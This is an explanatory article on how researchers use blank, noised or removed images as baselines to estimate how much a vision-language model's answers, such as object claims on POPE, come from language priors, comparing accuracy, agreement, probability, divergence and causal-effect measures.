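# Blank, noised and removed images as baselines for measuring how much a vision-language model relies on language priors

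## How a vision-language model answers, and why it is rerun without the picture

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also receives an image, which another network has converted into a sequence of vectors. It can caption a photograph or answer questions about it. Its output depends partly on the image and partly on its *language prior*, which is what the model would tend to answer from the words and its training alone. Researchers commonly estimate how much of an answer comes from the prior by rerunning the model on the same question with the image blanked, noised or removed. They call this altered input the *baseline* and attribute whatever part of the answer stays the same to the prior.

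Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen without a refrigerator. A user asks whether there is a refrigerator in the image, and the model answers yes. This answer is an *object claim* (a statement by the model that an object is or is not in the image). It is also an *object hallucination*, because it asserts that an absent object is present. The model may have misread the pixels, so that a tall white cupboard produced much the same vectors as a refrigerator would. Or the vision part may have worked well enough, and the model answered yes because kitchens usually have refrigerators. Nobody can tell which happened from the word "yes" alone. The same problem affects correct answers, since a model that ignored the picture would have been right if the kitchen had contained a refrigerator. Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Ill-Posed by Design* that a correct answer may come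 from a prior and not from the image.

One photograph in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have marked 80 kinds of object, shows a man leaning against a refrigerator. *CLOSE* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 that is a standard test subject in this field, mentioned a bowl, a cup and a microwave in its caption, none of which the annotators had marked. In *HII-DPO* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues masked a known object out of a photograph, had a model describe the result ten times, and kept the picture if at least five descriptions still mentioned the object. About 800 pictures, including some of kitchens, passed this test for every model they tried. Because the collection contains only pictures that passed, it shows that all these models sometimes mention objects that have been removed, but not how often they mention absent objects in ordinary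 photographs.

A wrong answer can also come from the wording of the question. *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone with eight propellers that a model says has four. The model may count badly, it may have learned that a typical drone has four, or the question may have contained a misleading description. The paper uses "language prior" only for the learned knowledge and treats the misleading question as a separate fault. Rerunning the model without the picture leaves the question unchanged, so it does not distinguish between the two.

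Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) tried to separate misreading from expectation without blanking the image. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, they asked five models about objects in the picture, absent objects unrelated to the scene, and absent objects that would fit the scene. On COCO's object categories, LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 94.8% of the time for present objects and 91.1% for unrelated absent ones, but only 54.6% for absent ones that fit the scene. The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 94.0%, 97.2% and 81.5%. The researchers attribute the drop for objects that fit the scene to learned co-occurrence. That is plausible, but misreading could account for part of it, since a kitchen contains more things that look like a refrigerator than a beach does.

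In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the vision encoder by itself on questions that LLaVA-1.5 had got wrong. They compared the encoder's vector for the image with its vector for a phrase naming the object, which gave the right answer 83% of the time. They conclude that object hallucinations come mainly from the language side, but the precision and recall they report (83.7% and 98.3%) weaken that conclusion. If "yes" is the positive class, as is usual for such questions, those figures imply that in about four fifths of the wrong answers, LLaVA-1.5 had denied an object that was there. Where it had hallucinated an object that was absent, the encoder would have been right only about one time in seven.

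Rerunning the model without the picture works for any question and doesn't require a list of plausible objects or a separate test of the encoder, but the experimenter must decide where in the model to remove the picture.

### From pixels to answer

Most VLMs process a picture in the same order. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps for LLaVA-1.5. Software first makes the picture square and resizes it, to 336 × 336 pixels according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). It also normalises the red, green and blue channels by subtracting each channel's fixed average and dividing by its fixed spread, so that a pixel of exactly average colour becomes zero. A vision encoder (here CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions) then divides the picture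 into a 24 × 24 grid and outputs one vector for each of the 576 patches.

A small network, the projector, converts these vectors to the length the language model uses for words. In the first LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the projector was a single matrix multiplication; in LLaVA-1.5 it has two layers. The 576 converted vectors, called *visual tokens*, fill a part of the prompt called the image slot, next to the text tokens. If the text has *M* tokens, the language model receives a sequence of 576 + *M* vectors.

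From this sequence the language model computes a score, or *logit*, for every entry in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With *v* for the image, *x* for the question and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens generated so far, the notation of Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, gives

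$$p_\theta(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp \mathrm{logit}_\theta(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{w} \exp \mathrm{logit}_\theta(w \mid v, x, y_{<t})}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For the refrigerator question, the contest is between "Yes" and "No" at the first position of the answer. A caption repeats the step many times, and each word joins the input for the next one. This is how the word "kitchen" early in a caption can make "sink" more probable later on, an example that Yang and colleagues give.

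An experimenter can intervene at the pixels, the visual tokens or the whole image slot. Replacing the photograph with a black rectangle changes the pixels but not the processing steps, so the language model still receives 576 visual tokens, computed from the black image. Overwriting the visual tokens bypasses the encoder. Neo and colleagues overwrote the tokens at selected positions with an average token computed from 50,000 images, to find out where in the sequence the information about an object is located. Leaving out the image slot shortens the sequence from 576 + *M* vectors to *M*.

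Newer models complicate these interventions. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that Gemma 3 reduces an 896 × 896 picture from 4,096 patch vectors to 256 visual tokens. That count is fixed, but in Qwen3-VL it varies with the size of the picture, so a blank replacement of a different size also changes the length of the prompt. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model. Overwriting only the visual tokens at the language model's input would leave those added features in place. MOSS-VL does not place visual tokens in its text sequence. Its language model accesses them through 12 separate cross-attention layers, and the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) mentions only a placeholder and a few timestamp tokens per frame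 in the text.

### POPE

Most measurements of object hallucination use POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. For each of 500 COCO photographs, POPE asks "Is there a … in the image?" about three objects that are present and three that are absent. It has three versions of 3,000 questions each, which share their "yes" questions but differ in how they choose the absent objects. The random version chooses them by chance, the popular version takes the most frequent objects in the whole collection, and the adversarial version takes those that most often appear with the objects in the picture. The refrigerator question is of the adversarial kind, and Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) use it as an example in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*.

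Half the correct answers are yes and half are no, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%. Several early models almost always answered yes. In 2023, the original LLaVA did so on 99.1% of the adversarial questions and scored 50.8%. LLaVA-1.5-7B does far better. In Jayakumar and Thilak's run, it wrongly said that 182 of the 1,500 absent objects were present in the adversarial version, and 43 in the random version.

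Differences of a few points on POPE may come from wrong labels or from how software extracts the answer. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) relabelled the photographs by hand and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels and 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong, and a further 13.8% and 4.3%, respectively, were ambiguous. LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary has several entries for "yes" and "no", which differ in capitalization and in whether they begin with a space. When Jayakumar and Thilak compared the logits of two entries that the model never outputs at the answer position, its adversarial F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 76.1. With the right entries, the score was 82.2, although the model's behaviour was identical. A real-image run and a baseline run are therefore comparable only if the experimenter extracts the answers the same way in both.

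### The baselines and what they assume

The table lists the usual baselines and what each feeds the model.

| Baseline | Point of intervention | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Removed image (text-only run) | Image slot | The question, with no visual tokens |
| Placeholder tokens | Visual tokens | An image slot full of stand-in vectors, such as copies of an average visual token |
| Black image | Pixels | A uniform picture with all colour channels at their minimum |
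| White image | Pixels | A uniform picture with all colour channels at their maximum |
| Grey image | Pixels | A uniform picture with all colour channels at one middle value, such as 127 out of 255 |
| Mean-filled image | Pixels | A uniform picture in the average colour that preprocessing subtracts, which reaches the encoder as zeros |
| Noised image | Pixels | The photograph mixed with random noise, or noise alone |
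| Blurred image | Pixels | The photograph without its fine detail |

Papers use the names of these baselines inconsistently. In *Seeing is Believing* (2026), the "Blank condition" has no image, while in *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the "no-image" setting uses a black image because some of its models require an image. The choice of baseline sometimes depends on which inputs a model can handle. Meivar and colleagues regard the text-only run as the cleanest probe of the language prior, but one of their twelve models, Molmo-7B-D, returned nothing without an image, so they gave it a grey one.

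In the kitchen example, the model answers once from the real photograph and once from the baseline. If it answers yes both times, experimenters attribute the claim to the prior. If the second answer is no, they attribute the first to the model's reading of the image. The *prior share* is the part of an answer, score or probability that a given measure attributes to the prior, and there are several formulas for it. The two runs are also used to reduce the model's reliance on the prior. In contrastive decoding, Leng and colleagues subtract the scores for a noised image from those for the original while the model generates text, so a flaw in the baseline affects the output.

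Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, gave the reasoning for an earlier generation of models. Removing an input should change a model's performance if the model has learned to use that input, and otherwise have no effect. They replaced the image features with their average over the dataset, aiming to make the input uninformative while keeping it *in distribution* (similar to the model's training data). The method assumes that the baseline removes the image's evidence and changes nothing else, and the following sections test that assumption.

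Replacing an image with noise can leave some of its evidence in place. *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026) replaces photographs with noise of the same average colour and spread, and explicitly does not assume that this removes every usable signal. A baseline can also add evidence. A black rectangle is still a picture, and it contains no refrigerator, so a "no" to a question about a refrigerator may correctly describe the rectangle and reveal little about how strongly the model associates kitchens with refrigerators.

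The question mentions a refrigerator but not a kitchen, so the model can learn only from the image that the room is a kitchen, and the baseline removes that information. *HalLoc* (2025) distinguishes a language prior, triggered by the question alone, from an image prior, triggered by the visual context. If an image prior leads the model to report a refrigerator that isn't there, the error might disappear in the baseline run and be mistaken for a misreading of the image.

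The choice of baseline can change the result substantially, which suggests that not every baseline does only what the method assumes. In a test of driving decisions in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026), the small model SmolVLM chose the same action as it had with the original image on 90% of frames when a grey rectangle replaced the image of the road, but on 10% when the image was removed.

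## Turning two runs into a number

The 90% and 10% for SmolVLM are rates of agreement between the real-image run and the baseline run. Other studies compare the two runs by accuracy, answer probability or the model's internal vectors. These measures can give very different prior shares for the same pair of runs, and some can give a share below zero.

### Accuracy

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, subtracted models' accuracy without the image from their accuracy with it. They gave six open models open-ended questions about 540 images. On questions taken from existing benchmarks, the models were right 40–69% of the time with the image and 5–9% without it, and the researchers attribute the gap to the image. Lucky guesses matter little because a model can rarely guess an open-ended answer.

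To get a share, researchers divide the baseline accuracy by the real-image accuracy, which gives the *accuracy retained*. On multiple-choice questions this ratio is too high, because a model that picks between two options at random is still right half the time. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, therefore subtract the accuracy expected by chance, *c*, from both numbers:

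$$\text{accuracy retained} = \frac{a_{\text{base}}}{a_{\text{real}}} \qquad\qquad \text{corrected for chance} = \frac{a_{\text{base}} - c}{a_{\text{real}} - c}$$

They set *c* to 1/*k* for questions with *k* options and to zero for free-form answers. Before this correction, Qwen2.5-VL-3B retained 0.83 of its accuracy on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. After correction, the figures were 0.27 and 0.66. On MMVP, whose questions have two options, the model scored 66% with the picture and 50% without, so it retained 0.76 of its accuracy before correction and none after.

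The corrected figure depends on *c*. On HallusionBench's yes/no questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 59.8% with the image and 47.5% without it, so its retention is 0.79 if *c* is zero and −0.26 if *c* is 0.5. The ratio also becomes unstable when real-image accuracy is close to chance. On a set of multiple-choice questions where chance was 26.8%, InternVL3-9B scored 29.4% with the image and 20.5% without it. Its corrected retention was −2.44, with a 95% interval from about −18 to 6.5. Gemma-3 scored below chance even with the image, so Ye and colleagues left its ratio undefined.

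Retention measures how often the prior is right, not how strong it is. Suppose a model answers "no" to every POPE question when the picture is blank. Half of POPE's correct answers are "no", so the model scores 50% and its corrected retention is zero, the same as random guessing. Or suppose the experimenter asks about refrigerators only in kitchens that have none, and the model answers "yes" every time without the picture. Its prior is very strong, but it scores 0%, and if it is right 90% of the time with the picture, its corrected retention is −1.25.

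### Answers

Answer agreement doesn't require correct labels. With $a_{V,i}$ for the model's answer to question *i* with the image and $a_{B,i}$ for its baseline answer, it is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_{V,i} = a_{B,i}]$$

where the bold 1 equals one if the two answers match and zero otherwise. The problem is that answers can match by coincidence, especially if there are only two options. If the real-image run says "yes" to half of POPE's questions and the baseline run says "no" to all of them, agreement is 50%, even if the model took every real-image answer from the picture.

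Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, sorted the questions of six benchmarks by whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer with and without the image. Their counts imply agreement of 77% and 66% on the two yes/no benchmarks and between 30% and 45% on the four multiple-choice ones. The yes/no questions may be easier to answer from text, but answers that match by chance probably explain part of the gap. Disagreement doesn't prove that the model used the image either, since a model that samples its answers can give different ones in two runs with the same picture.

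*Seeing is Believing* tries to avoid coincidental agreement by using pictures that contradict the prior. Its benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, has 4,500 images of rare but real scenes, such as a square watermelon. Each comes with a four-option question whose correct answer goes against the usual expectation. The model first answers from the question and options alone, and then with the picture. The *prior adherence rate* (PAR) is how often the model keeps its text-only answer when that answer is wrong:

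$$\text{PAR} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,a_{B,i} \neq a_i^*} \mathbf{1}[a_{V,i} = a_{B,i}]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_{B,i} \neq a_i^*]}$$

Here $a_i^*$ is the correct answer. The text-only run is necessary because models differ in their priors. When the researchers compared six models without images, the models gave the same answer less than 80% of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B's prior for a dolphin's color was pink. In older benchmarks of this kind, models could answer over 15% of the questions correctly without the image. The paper attributes this to lucky guesses, questions that hint at something unusual, and models whose prior happens to be the unusual answer.

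PAR was 26.0% for GPT-5.5, 30.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 72.1% for the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model. GPT-5.5 answered 69.9% of the same questions correctly and chose one of the other wrong options on the remaining 4%. So about 87% of its errors matched its text-only answer, compared with the 33% or so expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. This is good evidence that the errors follow expectation, but it doesn't rule out misreading, because a model that sees a square watermelon poorly may well take it for a round one.

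PAR loses this advantage on yes/no questions. With only two options, if the text-only answer is wrong, the model keeps it exactly when its real-image answer is also wrong, so PAR equals the error rate on those questions.

*Seeing is Believing* concludes that prior adherence does not improve with scale. That may be true for some question categories, but the paper's overall figures suggest otherwise. In all six open model families, the largest model has a lower PAR than the smallest. For Qwen2.5-VL, PAR falls from 63.2% at 3 billion parameters to 37.0% at 72 billion.

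PAR can also fall because the baseline run has changed. One training method, which penalises answers that a model also gives for an empty image, lowered the PAR of Qwen3-VL-8B from 42.7% to 32.1%. It also raised the number of questions the model got right without a picture from 147 to 385, which the paper interprets as a sign that the text-only answers had become more random. A random wrong answer is less likely to recur when the model sees the picture. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose from 51.3% to 61.9%, so the model probably made better use of the pictures too, but PAR alone cannot show how much.

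### Probabilities

An answer changes only when another option overtakes it, while probabilities also reveal smaller shifts. Measuring them requires access to the model's token probabilities, which is why *Seeing is Believing* reports no such figures for GPT-5.5, Claude or Gemini. The simplest measure is the difference in log-probability,

$$\Delta = \ln p_{\text{real}}(y) - \ln p_{\text{base}}(y)$$

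for an answer *y*. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) calls this kind of difference visual information gain and applies it to training answers token by token. It is negative when the image makes the recorded answer less probable, and the paper notes that images can increase a model's uncertainty on benchmarks that depend mostly on text.

*Seeing is Believing* uses the same name for a different formula, the change in the log-odds of the correct answer:

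$$\text{VIG} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{real}}(a^*)}{1 - p_{\text{real}}(a^*)} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{base}}(a^*)}{1 - p_{\text{base}}(a^*)}$$

The paper adds a small constant to each numerator and denominator so that no term becomes infinite. The two formulas differ most when the model is nearly certain. If the image raises the probability of an answer from 0.98 to 0.99, the log-probability rises by 0.01 and the log-odds by 0.70. The average VIG for Qwen3-VL-8B was 10.64, about the change in log-odds when a probability rises from 0.005 to 0.995. An average that large depends heavily on very small differences in probability near 0 and 1.

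An invented example shows how much the result depends on the formula. Asked whether a photograph of a kitchen contains a refrigerator, a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "yes" and 0.10 to "no". The experimenter reruns it with three baselines and divides each result by the real-image value, once using probabilities and once using log-odds.

| Run (invented numbers) | P(yes) | Answer | Probability ratio | Log-odds of yes | Log-odds ratio |
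|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 0.90 | Yes | 1.00 | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| Text-only | 0.60 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Black image | 0.30 | No | 0.33 | −0.85 | −0.39 |
| Noised image | 0.75 | Yes | 0.83 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

The probability of "yes" is 0.60 in the text-only run and 0.90 with the real image, a ratio of 0.67. The log-odds are ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405 and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.197, a ratio of 0.18. A paper could therefore attribute 67% of the claim to the prior using the ratio of probabilities, 18% using the ratio of log-odds, or all of it using answer agreement, since the answer is "yes" in both runs.

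The share for the black image is negative because the model gives "no" a higher probability than "yes" with that image, which puts the log-odds below zero. At zero, the two answers are equally likely. Replacing the black image with the photograph raises the log-odds by 3.04, which is more than their final value of 2.20, so the share can't be read as part of a whole. A share can also exceed 1, as it would here if the baseline had a "yes" probability of 0.95.

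A probability ratio cannot be negative, so it conceals a change in the model's answer. It also depends on which answer the experimenter looks at. For "no", the text-only ratio is 0.40/0.10 = 4, so the prior would account for 400% of the probability of "no". The log-odds ratio is the same for both answers, but it becomes very large when the real-image probability is close to 0.5, because its denominator is then close to zero. A reported share means little unless the paper names the scale. Differences cause fewer problems because they don't need a denominator. In this example, removing the image lowered the log-odds of "yes" by 1.79.

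The example also assumes that "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers. A model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, and researchers usually rescale the candidate answers' probabilities to add up to 1. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) points out that rescaling can make a model look confident when it gave every candidate a low probability. If "yes" has a probability of 0.006 and "no" has 0.004, rescaling produces the same 0.60 and 0.40 as in the table. The paper treats the model as having no preference when the candidates' total probability falls below a threshold.

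Some papers compare whole distributions. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{real}} \parallel P_{\text{base}}) = \sum_w P_{\text{real}}(w) \ln \frac{P_{\text{real}}(w)}{P_{\text{base}}(w)}$$

and interprets it as the information that the image adds about the next token. Strictly, that interpretation requires the baseline distribution to be the average of the model's distributions over all the images it might have received, and a network run without an image need not produce that average. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the mean of the two and is always finite. *PEAR* (2026) needs only the probability of the token that the model actually generated. With *r* for the baseline probability divided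 by the real-image probability, its score is *r* − ln *r* − 1.

None of these scores has a sign, so they don't distinguish an image that supports the answer from one that counts against it. In the invented example, the *PEAR* score for the text-only run is 0.07. Swapping the probabilities, to 0.60 with the image and 0.90 without it, would give 0.09, although the image would then be evidence against the refrigerator. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.23 for the text-only run, 0.07 for the noised image and 0.79 for the black one. The model therefore appears to depend most on the picture when the baseline is black, but some of that divergence may come from its reaction to the black rectangle.

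### Vectors inside the model

Long and colleagues argue that outputs conceal much of what the image does, and they compare the model's internal vectors. In every layer they take the vector for the last token, once with the image and once without, and compute the cosine distance between the two, which is zero if both point in the same direction. From a certain layer onwards, this distance is clearly larger for questions whose answer depends on the image. They call that layer the visual integration point, *l*\*; in Qwen2.5-VL-7B it is layer 18 of 28. The average distance from there to the last layer, *L*, is the *total visual integration*:

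$$\text{TVI} = \frac{1}{L - l^* + 1} \sum_{l=l^*}^{L} d\!\left(z^l_{\text{vis}},\, z^l_{\text{blind}}\right)$$

A low TVI is meant to indicate a strong language prior. This was tested on two benchmarks whose pictures contradict expectations, VLind-Bench and ViLP, where a model should be right more often if it uses the image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rank correlation between TVI and correct answers was 0.72 on VLind-Bench and 0.63 on ViLP, compared with 0.30 and 0.51 for the divergence between outputs. The amount of attention to the visual tokens barely correlated with correctness. For InternVL3-8B, TVI had a large advantage on VLind-Bench but practically none on ViLP (0.571 against 0.562).

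The evidence for the integration point is partly circular. Long and colleagues counted a question as dependent on the image if removing the image changed the answer, and a changed answer more or less requires different vectors in the late layers. They therefore paired commonsense questions with irrelevant photographs as a control, and the distances were smaller than for ordinary visual questions, as expected. They chose *l*\* by eye, but an automatic rule that put it up to four layers away gave almost the same correlations.

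A larger distance doesn't mean proportionally better use of the image. When the researchers made Qwen2.5-VL-7B attend more to the visual tokens, TVI rose from 0.038 to 0.144, but accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 52.3%. They also say that on hard visual questions, a model can integrate a lot of visual information and still be wrong. Like the divergences, the distance has no direction, so it doesn't show whether the image supported a claim. Measuring it also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial systems.

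### The causal version

*Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) had already defined the contributions of question and image as causal effects. Its models, which predate today's VLMs, chose from a fixed list of answers and had separate branches for the question, the image and the combination of the two. Such models could score well by learning the usual answer to each type of question, without using the image. In an early dataset, answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was right about 90% of the time.

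Let *Z*(*q*, *v*, *k*) be the score of an answer, where *q* is the question, *v* the image and *k* the knowledge that the model extracts by combining them. An asterisk means that an input is absent. The *total effect* (TE) compares the normal run with a run that has neither question nor image:

$$\text{TE} = Z(q, v, k) - Z(q^*, v^*, k^*)$$

The *natural direct effect* (NDE) of the question is what the question achieves on its own, without the image or the combined knowledge:

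$$\text{NDE} = Z(q, v^*, k^*) - Z(q^*, v^*, k^*)$$

Niu and colleagues treat this as the language bias and subtract it. The reference without any input cancels, which leaves a remainder that they call the total indirect effect (TIE):

$$\text{TIE} = \text{TE} - \text{NDE} = Z(q, v, k) - Z(q, v^*, k^*)$$

The remainder contains only two terms. In a VLM, the real-image run supplies the first and the text-only run approximates the second, so comparing the two runs measures what the image adds to the question. Measuring what the question contributes also requires a reference run without the question, which none of the two-run measures above includes.

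Niu and colleagues had to assume a reference because their networks could not process an empty input. They assumed that a model with no input would guess uniformly, and represented each missing branch by a learned constant. The log-odds ratio contains much the same assumption. In the invented example, a uniform guess between "yes" and "no" has log-odds of zero, so the total effect is 2.20, the direct effect of the question is 0.41 and the remainder is 1.79. The direct effect divided by the total effect is 0.18, which matches the share in the table. The chance level that Ye and colleagues subtract is the equivalent reference for accuracy.

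The original LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly every question on POPE, so a uniform guess may be a poor assumption for yes/no questions about objects. Suppose the invented model also leans towards "yes", with a probability of 0.70 (log-odds 0.85) before it knows which object the question is about. The direct effect of asking about a refrigerator is then 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.44, which means the word "refrigerator" makes "yes" less likely. The total effect is 1.35 and the share is −0.33. The remainder is still 1.79, because it doesn't depend on the reference.

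Obtaining the reference from a VLM is difficult. Long and colleagues tried giving models an image without a question, but this gave no useful comparison. Most VLMs are not trained to respond to an image alone, so they respond unpredictably. An experimenter could instead keep the wording of the question and average over many object names, which would at least capture a general tendency to say "yes".

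The baseline matters here as well, because *v*\* in the formulas means that there is no image. A black rectangle is still an image, and a VLM can combine it with the question, so neither *v* nor *k* is absent. Subtracting a black-image run therefore compares the effects of two images.

Part of the direct effect is harmless. Niu and colleagues distinguish "bad" bias, such as assuming bananas are yellow, from "good" context, such as knowing a question about colour calls for a colour. A prior share computed over the whole vocabulary includes both.

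The remainder contains everything that depends on the image, including shortcuts from the image to an answer, a problem that Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues (2023) raised in *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering*. They report that the model from *Counterfactual VQA* sometimes named a conspicuous object when the question called for a number. They instead subtract a term that includes the separate scores for the question and the image, leaving only the effect of combining the two. With the same underlying model, accuracy on number questions rose from 13.0% to 52.9% on VQA-CP v2, a dataset whose usual answers differ between training and testing. They also changed how the model merges its scores, so the new subtraction may not explain the entire gain.

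The image prior in the kitchen example is a shortcut of this kind, and a two-run comparison counts it as part of the image's contribution. Today's VLMs don't have separate branches, so an experimenter cannot stop the model from combining the image and text while leaving both inputs in place.

### When the prior and the image agree

Now suppose the kitchen does contain a refrigerator. The text and the image are then each enough to make the model answer "yes", which is called *overdetermination*. If the experimenter removes the image, the answer is still "yes", and the usual rule attributes it to the prior, even though the model may have used the refrigerator in the image. An unchanged answer shows that the prior was enough to produce it, but not whether the model relied on the prior when it had the image. In the invented example, the answer is the same in the text-only run, yet the image raised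 the odds of "yes" sixfold, from 1.5 to 9.

Overdetermination should be common in ordinary photographs, where expectations are usually right, but evidence from Xiu and colleagues seems to suggest otherwise. They divide the information behind a model's answers into four parts: what image and text each provide by themselves (redundancy), what only the image provides, what only the text provides, and what emerges only from combining them (synergy). They estimated these parts by running 26 models with both inputs and then with one input replaced by noise that matched its usual average and spread. Redundancy was consistently small on POPE's adversarial questions and three other benchmarks.

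On POPE, however, the question format largely guarantees that result. A photograph alone can't indicate "yes" or "no", because it doesn't show which object the question is about. Each input can therefore provide hardly any information about the answer by itself, so synergy is bound to be large. The method also treats a model as undecided when its candidate answers score poorly, which may further reduce the measured overlap. Since the four parts describe a whole dataset, they don't show how many individual answers had two sufficient causes. The analysis does support the two-run comparison in one respect, because across the 26 models, the accuracy lost on POPE when the image was removed had a rank correlation of 0.74 with synergy.

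A picture that contradicts the prior avoids overdetermination. If the kitchen has no refrigerator and the model answers "yes" without the picture but "no" with it, the picture must have changed the answer. ViSiP-Bench therefore uses unusual scenes and first queries each model for its own prior. A "yes" in both runs is still ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the picture or misread it.

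Ye and colleagues go a step further and use pairs of pictures with the same question and different correct answers. One pair shows labelled points on a coordinate grid, and the question asks for the *x*-coordinate of the lowest point. It is −1 in one picture and 6 in the other. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both:

$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{pair}}} \sum_{j} C_{j,a}\, C_{j,b}$$

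where each *C* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that ignores the pictures and always picks its most probable answer responds identically to both, so it scores zero however good its prior is. Without images, Gemma-3 and InternVL3-9B retained 73% and 49% of their accuracy on ordinary free-form questions, but both scored exactly zero on 600 pairs that asked for the position of a named point. With images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved 45.5% of those pairs and the 7B version 76.8%.

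Pair accuracy doesn't need a baseline run, so it avoids the question of what a blank or missing picture does to the model. It measures whether a model can answer from the picture, but not how strong the prior is, and results from coordinate grids may not carry over to photographs of kitchens. POPE's adversarial questions are closer to the kitchen case. POPE doesn't score them in pairs, but an experimenter could match a photograph that contains a refrigerator with one that doesn't and give credit only when the model answers "yes" for the first and "no" for the second.

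## What a picture-free run is supposed to estimate

Measuring how strong a prior is requires a definition of it. Long and colleagues complain that earlier studies mostly tested models on specially built datasets without giving a general one. In practice, papers use "language prior" for three quantities, which can differ for the same model and question. With *x* for the question, *y* for an answer and *v* for an image, they are:

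- the *language model's prior*, $p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$: what the underlying language model predicts from the text
- the *text-only answer*, $p_\theta(y \mid \varnothing, x)$: what the VLM answers when it receives no image
- the *image average*, $\mathbb{E}_{v \sim P(v \mid x)}[p_\theta(y \mid v, x)]$: what the VLM answers on average over the images that could have accompanied the question

*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) defines the prior through the VLM's language component. It compares the component's own prediction for a missing word, $\hat{w}$, with the correct word:

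$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\hat{w} \mid x)}{P(\hat{w} \mid x) + P(w^{\text{gold}} \mid x)}$$

If the component gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.30 and the correct word, "cupboard", 0.10, the score is 0.75. Training with images usually changes the weights of the language model a VLM started from, so the original model and the component inside the VLM can give different scores. *Seeing is Believing* uses the text-only answer.

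A VLM also learns from captions what people tend to write about pictures. Lin, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2024) using SugarCrepe, a benchmark that pairs each correct caption with a plausible wrong one. Three language models, given only the captions, chose the correct one 50%, 54% and 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. BLIP, a captioning VLM from 2022, chose it 75% of the time with random noise in place of the photograph. BLIP contains a different language model from those three, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training with images. Still, the gap is large enough that a separate language model is a poor substitute for the VLM's own prior.

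Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Decoding*, first define the language prior as the distribution over answers without the image, and then write it as an average over *n* sampled images:

$$P(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim P(v \mid x)}\left[P(y \mid v, x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} P(y \mid v_j, x)$$

In probability theory the two definitions agree, because averaging over an unknown removes it, but they need not agree for a neural network. The network's text-only answer could match its average over images if training had often left out the picture at random, because that average would then be the best available prediction. Ordinary training on questions with their pictures attached does nothing to make the two match.

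### A case with two pictures

Suppose only two photographs could accompany the question "Is there a refrigerator in the image?" One is the kitchen from the invented example, for which the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90. The other is a beach, for which it gives 0.04. If a share *w* of the pictures are kitchens, the image average is

$$\bar{p}(\text{yes}) = 0.90\,w + 0.04\,(1 - w)$$

The image average is 0.47 if half the pictures are kitchens, 0.69 if three quarters are and 0.26 if one quarter are. In the earlier example, the same model gave "yes" a probability of 0.30 for a black image. That would equal the image average only if about 30% of the pictures were kitchens, but the model's response to a black, white or grey image doesn't depend on how common kitchens are.

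The right value of *w* depends on who asks the question and why. Lin and colleagues mention that in an early question-answering dataset, the answer to "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time, presumably because people asked about clocks they could see. POPE is designed to have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. So a model's image average for the same question can differ between datasets. An average over random photographs, most of which contain no clock, would be different again.

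In a caption, the words so far also affect which pictures are likely. For the next word $y_t$, the average should be

$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \sum_v P(v \mid y_{<t})\, P(y_t \mid v, y_{<t})$$

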